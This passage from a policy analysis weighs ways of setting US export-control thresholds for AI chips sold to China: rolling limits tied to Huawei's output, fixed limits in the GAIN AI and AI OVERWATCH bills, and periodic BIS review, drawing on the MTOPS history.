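The Ascend 910C shows how much the threshold depends on judgement. The H200 has about a third more TPP than the 910C, but Del Sozzo and colleagues describe it as only "marginally more powerful". If BIS agreed, the proposal could permit the H200 too. But if Huawei's reliance on Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory means the 910C does not count as Chinese production, the limit would have to be lower, perhaps much lower for memory bandwidth.

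Quantities are also uncertain. Moolenaar cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while American companies deployed about 14 million AI chips. By count, Huawei's maximum is 1.4% of the American figure. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that puts Huawei's production capacity at 5.3% of Nvidia's in the same year, falling to 2.2% in 2027. The two percentages compare different things, but an official enforcing a 10% cap would have to reconcile them and also estimate the number of smuggled chips. In June 2026, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) called for regular reports on the TPP, memory and interconnect bandwidth of Chinese AI chips, which would provide much of the data a rolling limit would need.

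Lobbying would shift to those estimates. Nvidia would benefit if officials overestimated Huawei, and so would Huawei's customers, because an impressive announcement could get them better American chips. Computer companies made the same kind of argument in 2001 when they warned about foreign competitors. Exporters would also find the limit hard to predict, since it would change every year, and could even fall, based on intelligence they couldn't see. Of the three methods, this one best fits the aim of limiting what China gains from American chips, but it is also the easiest to get wrong.

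### Limits written into law

In October 2025 Moolenaar also introduced a bill with fixed numbers, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which would make companies offer advanced data-centre chips to American customers before selling them to China. It covers any such chip that reaches the TPP and density limits already in 3A090, or any of the three bandwidth limits that Intel reportedly gave its Chinese customers in April 2025. Those bandwidth limits came from private letters, and the bill would write them into public law.

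The bill's thresholds changed as it developed. An earlier version covered any processor with a TPP of 2,400 or a performance density above 3.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. The density limit alone would have covered small chips such as Nvidia's L2. The Senate text in the Congressional Record (2025) went further for the most powerful chips, making it US policy to deny export licences for those with a TPP of 4,800 or above. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) objected to the bill's requirements for exporters, warning that they could drive customers to foreign suppliers.

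A second bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, uses the same numbers as the House text. According to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk, it would also freeze the calculation method as it stood on December 15, 2025. Officials could not change the limits until 18 months after the government had sent Congress a required strategy, and then only by majority vote of a committee. PolicySoup's *H.R. 6875 (119th)* identifies the committee as the Operating Committee for Export Policy and adds that Congress could block individual licences.

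Both bills fix these numbers but also cover every chip in 3A090, so BIS could still tighten the rules by adding chips to that entry. But BIS would lose the power to relax a limit or abandon a measure that no longer works. Under the House version of the GAIN AI Act, it could add new technical tests after 24 months but could not remove the old ones. A TPP of 4,800 is already only 8% of the fastest B300's, and after three more years of growth it would be less than 2% of the best chip's. By then the law could cover many modest data-centre processors.

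Mistakes would also be harder to correct. The House text defines TPP and performance density by reference to 3A090 but defines neither kind of bandwidth. Read literally, its interconnect test might cover network switches, which a similar either-or test would have caught in 2022. Congress would have to pass another law to fix such an error, while BIS can fix one quickly. BIS filed its November 2026 rule on the 16th, and the rule took effect three days later, as Morrison Foerster notes.

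Replacing a measure written into law can take years. In July 2002, the Commerce Secretary told GAO that "statutory change is needed to replace or eliminate" MTOPS. Exporters kept using it until 2006, although experts had already rejected it.

The case for a statute is that the White House can influence any limit an agency is free to revise, while fixed numbers in law would be protected from a sudden deal or a persuasive company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on the H200 within weeks of President Trump's decision to allow sales. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule. Lawfare describes the AI OVERWATCH Act as part of a struggle between Congress and the president over who controls export policy.

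Congress could instead let BIS set the limits and require regular reviews. The experts who met in 1997 recommended re-examining any measure every two years. But a duty to give reasons is weak by itself. The 1998 law required the President to justify each new computer limit. After critical audits in 2000 and 2002, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found the analysis incomplete. A stronger law would let BIS tighten a limit immediately but require it to publish the analysis before relaxing one.
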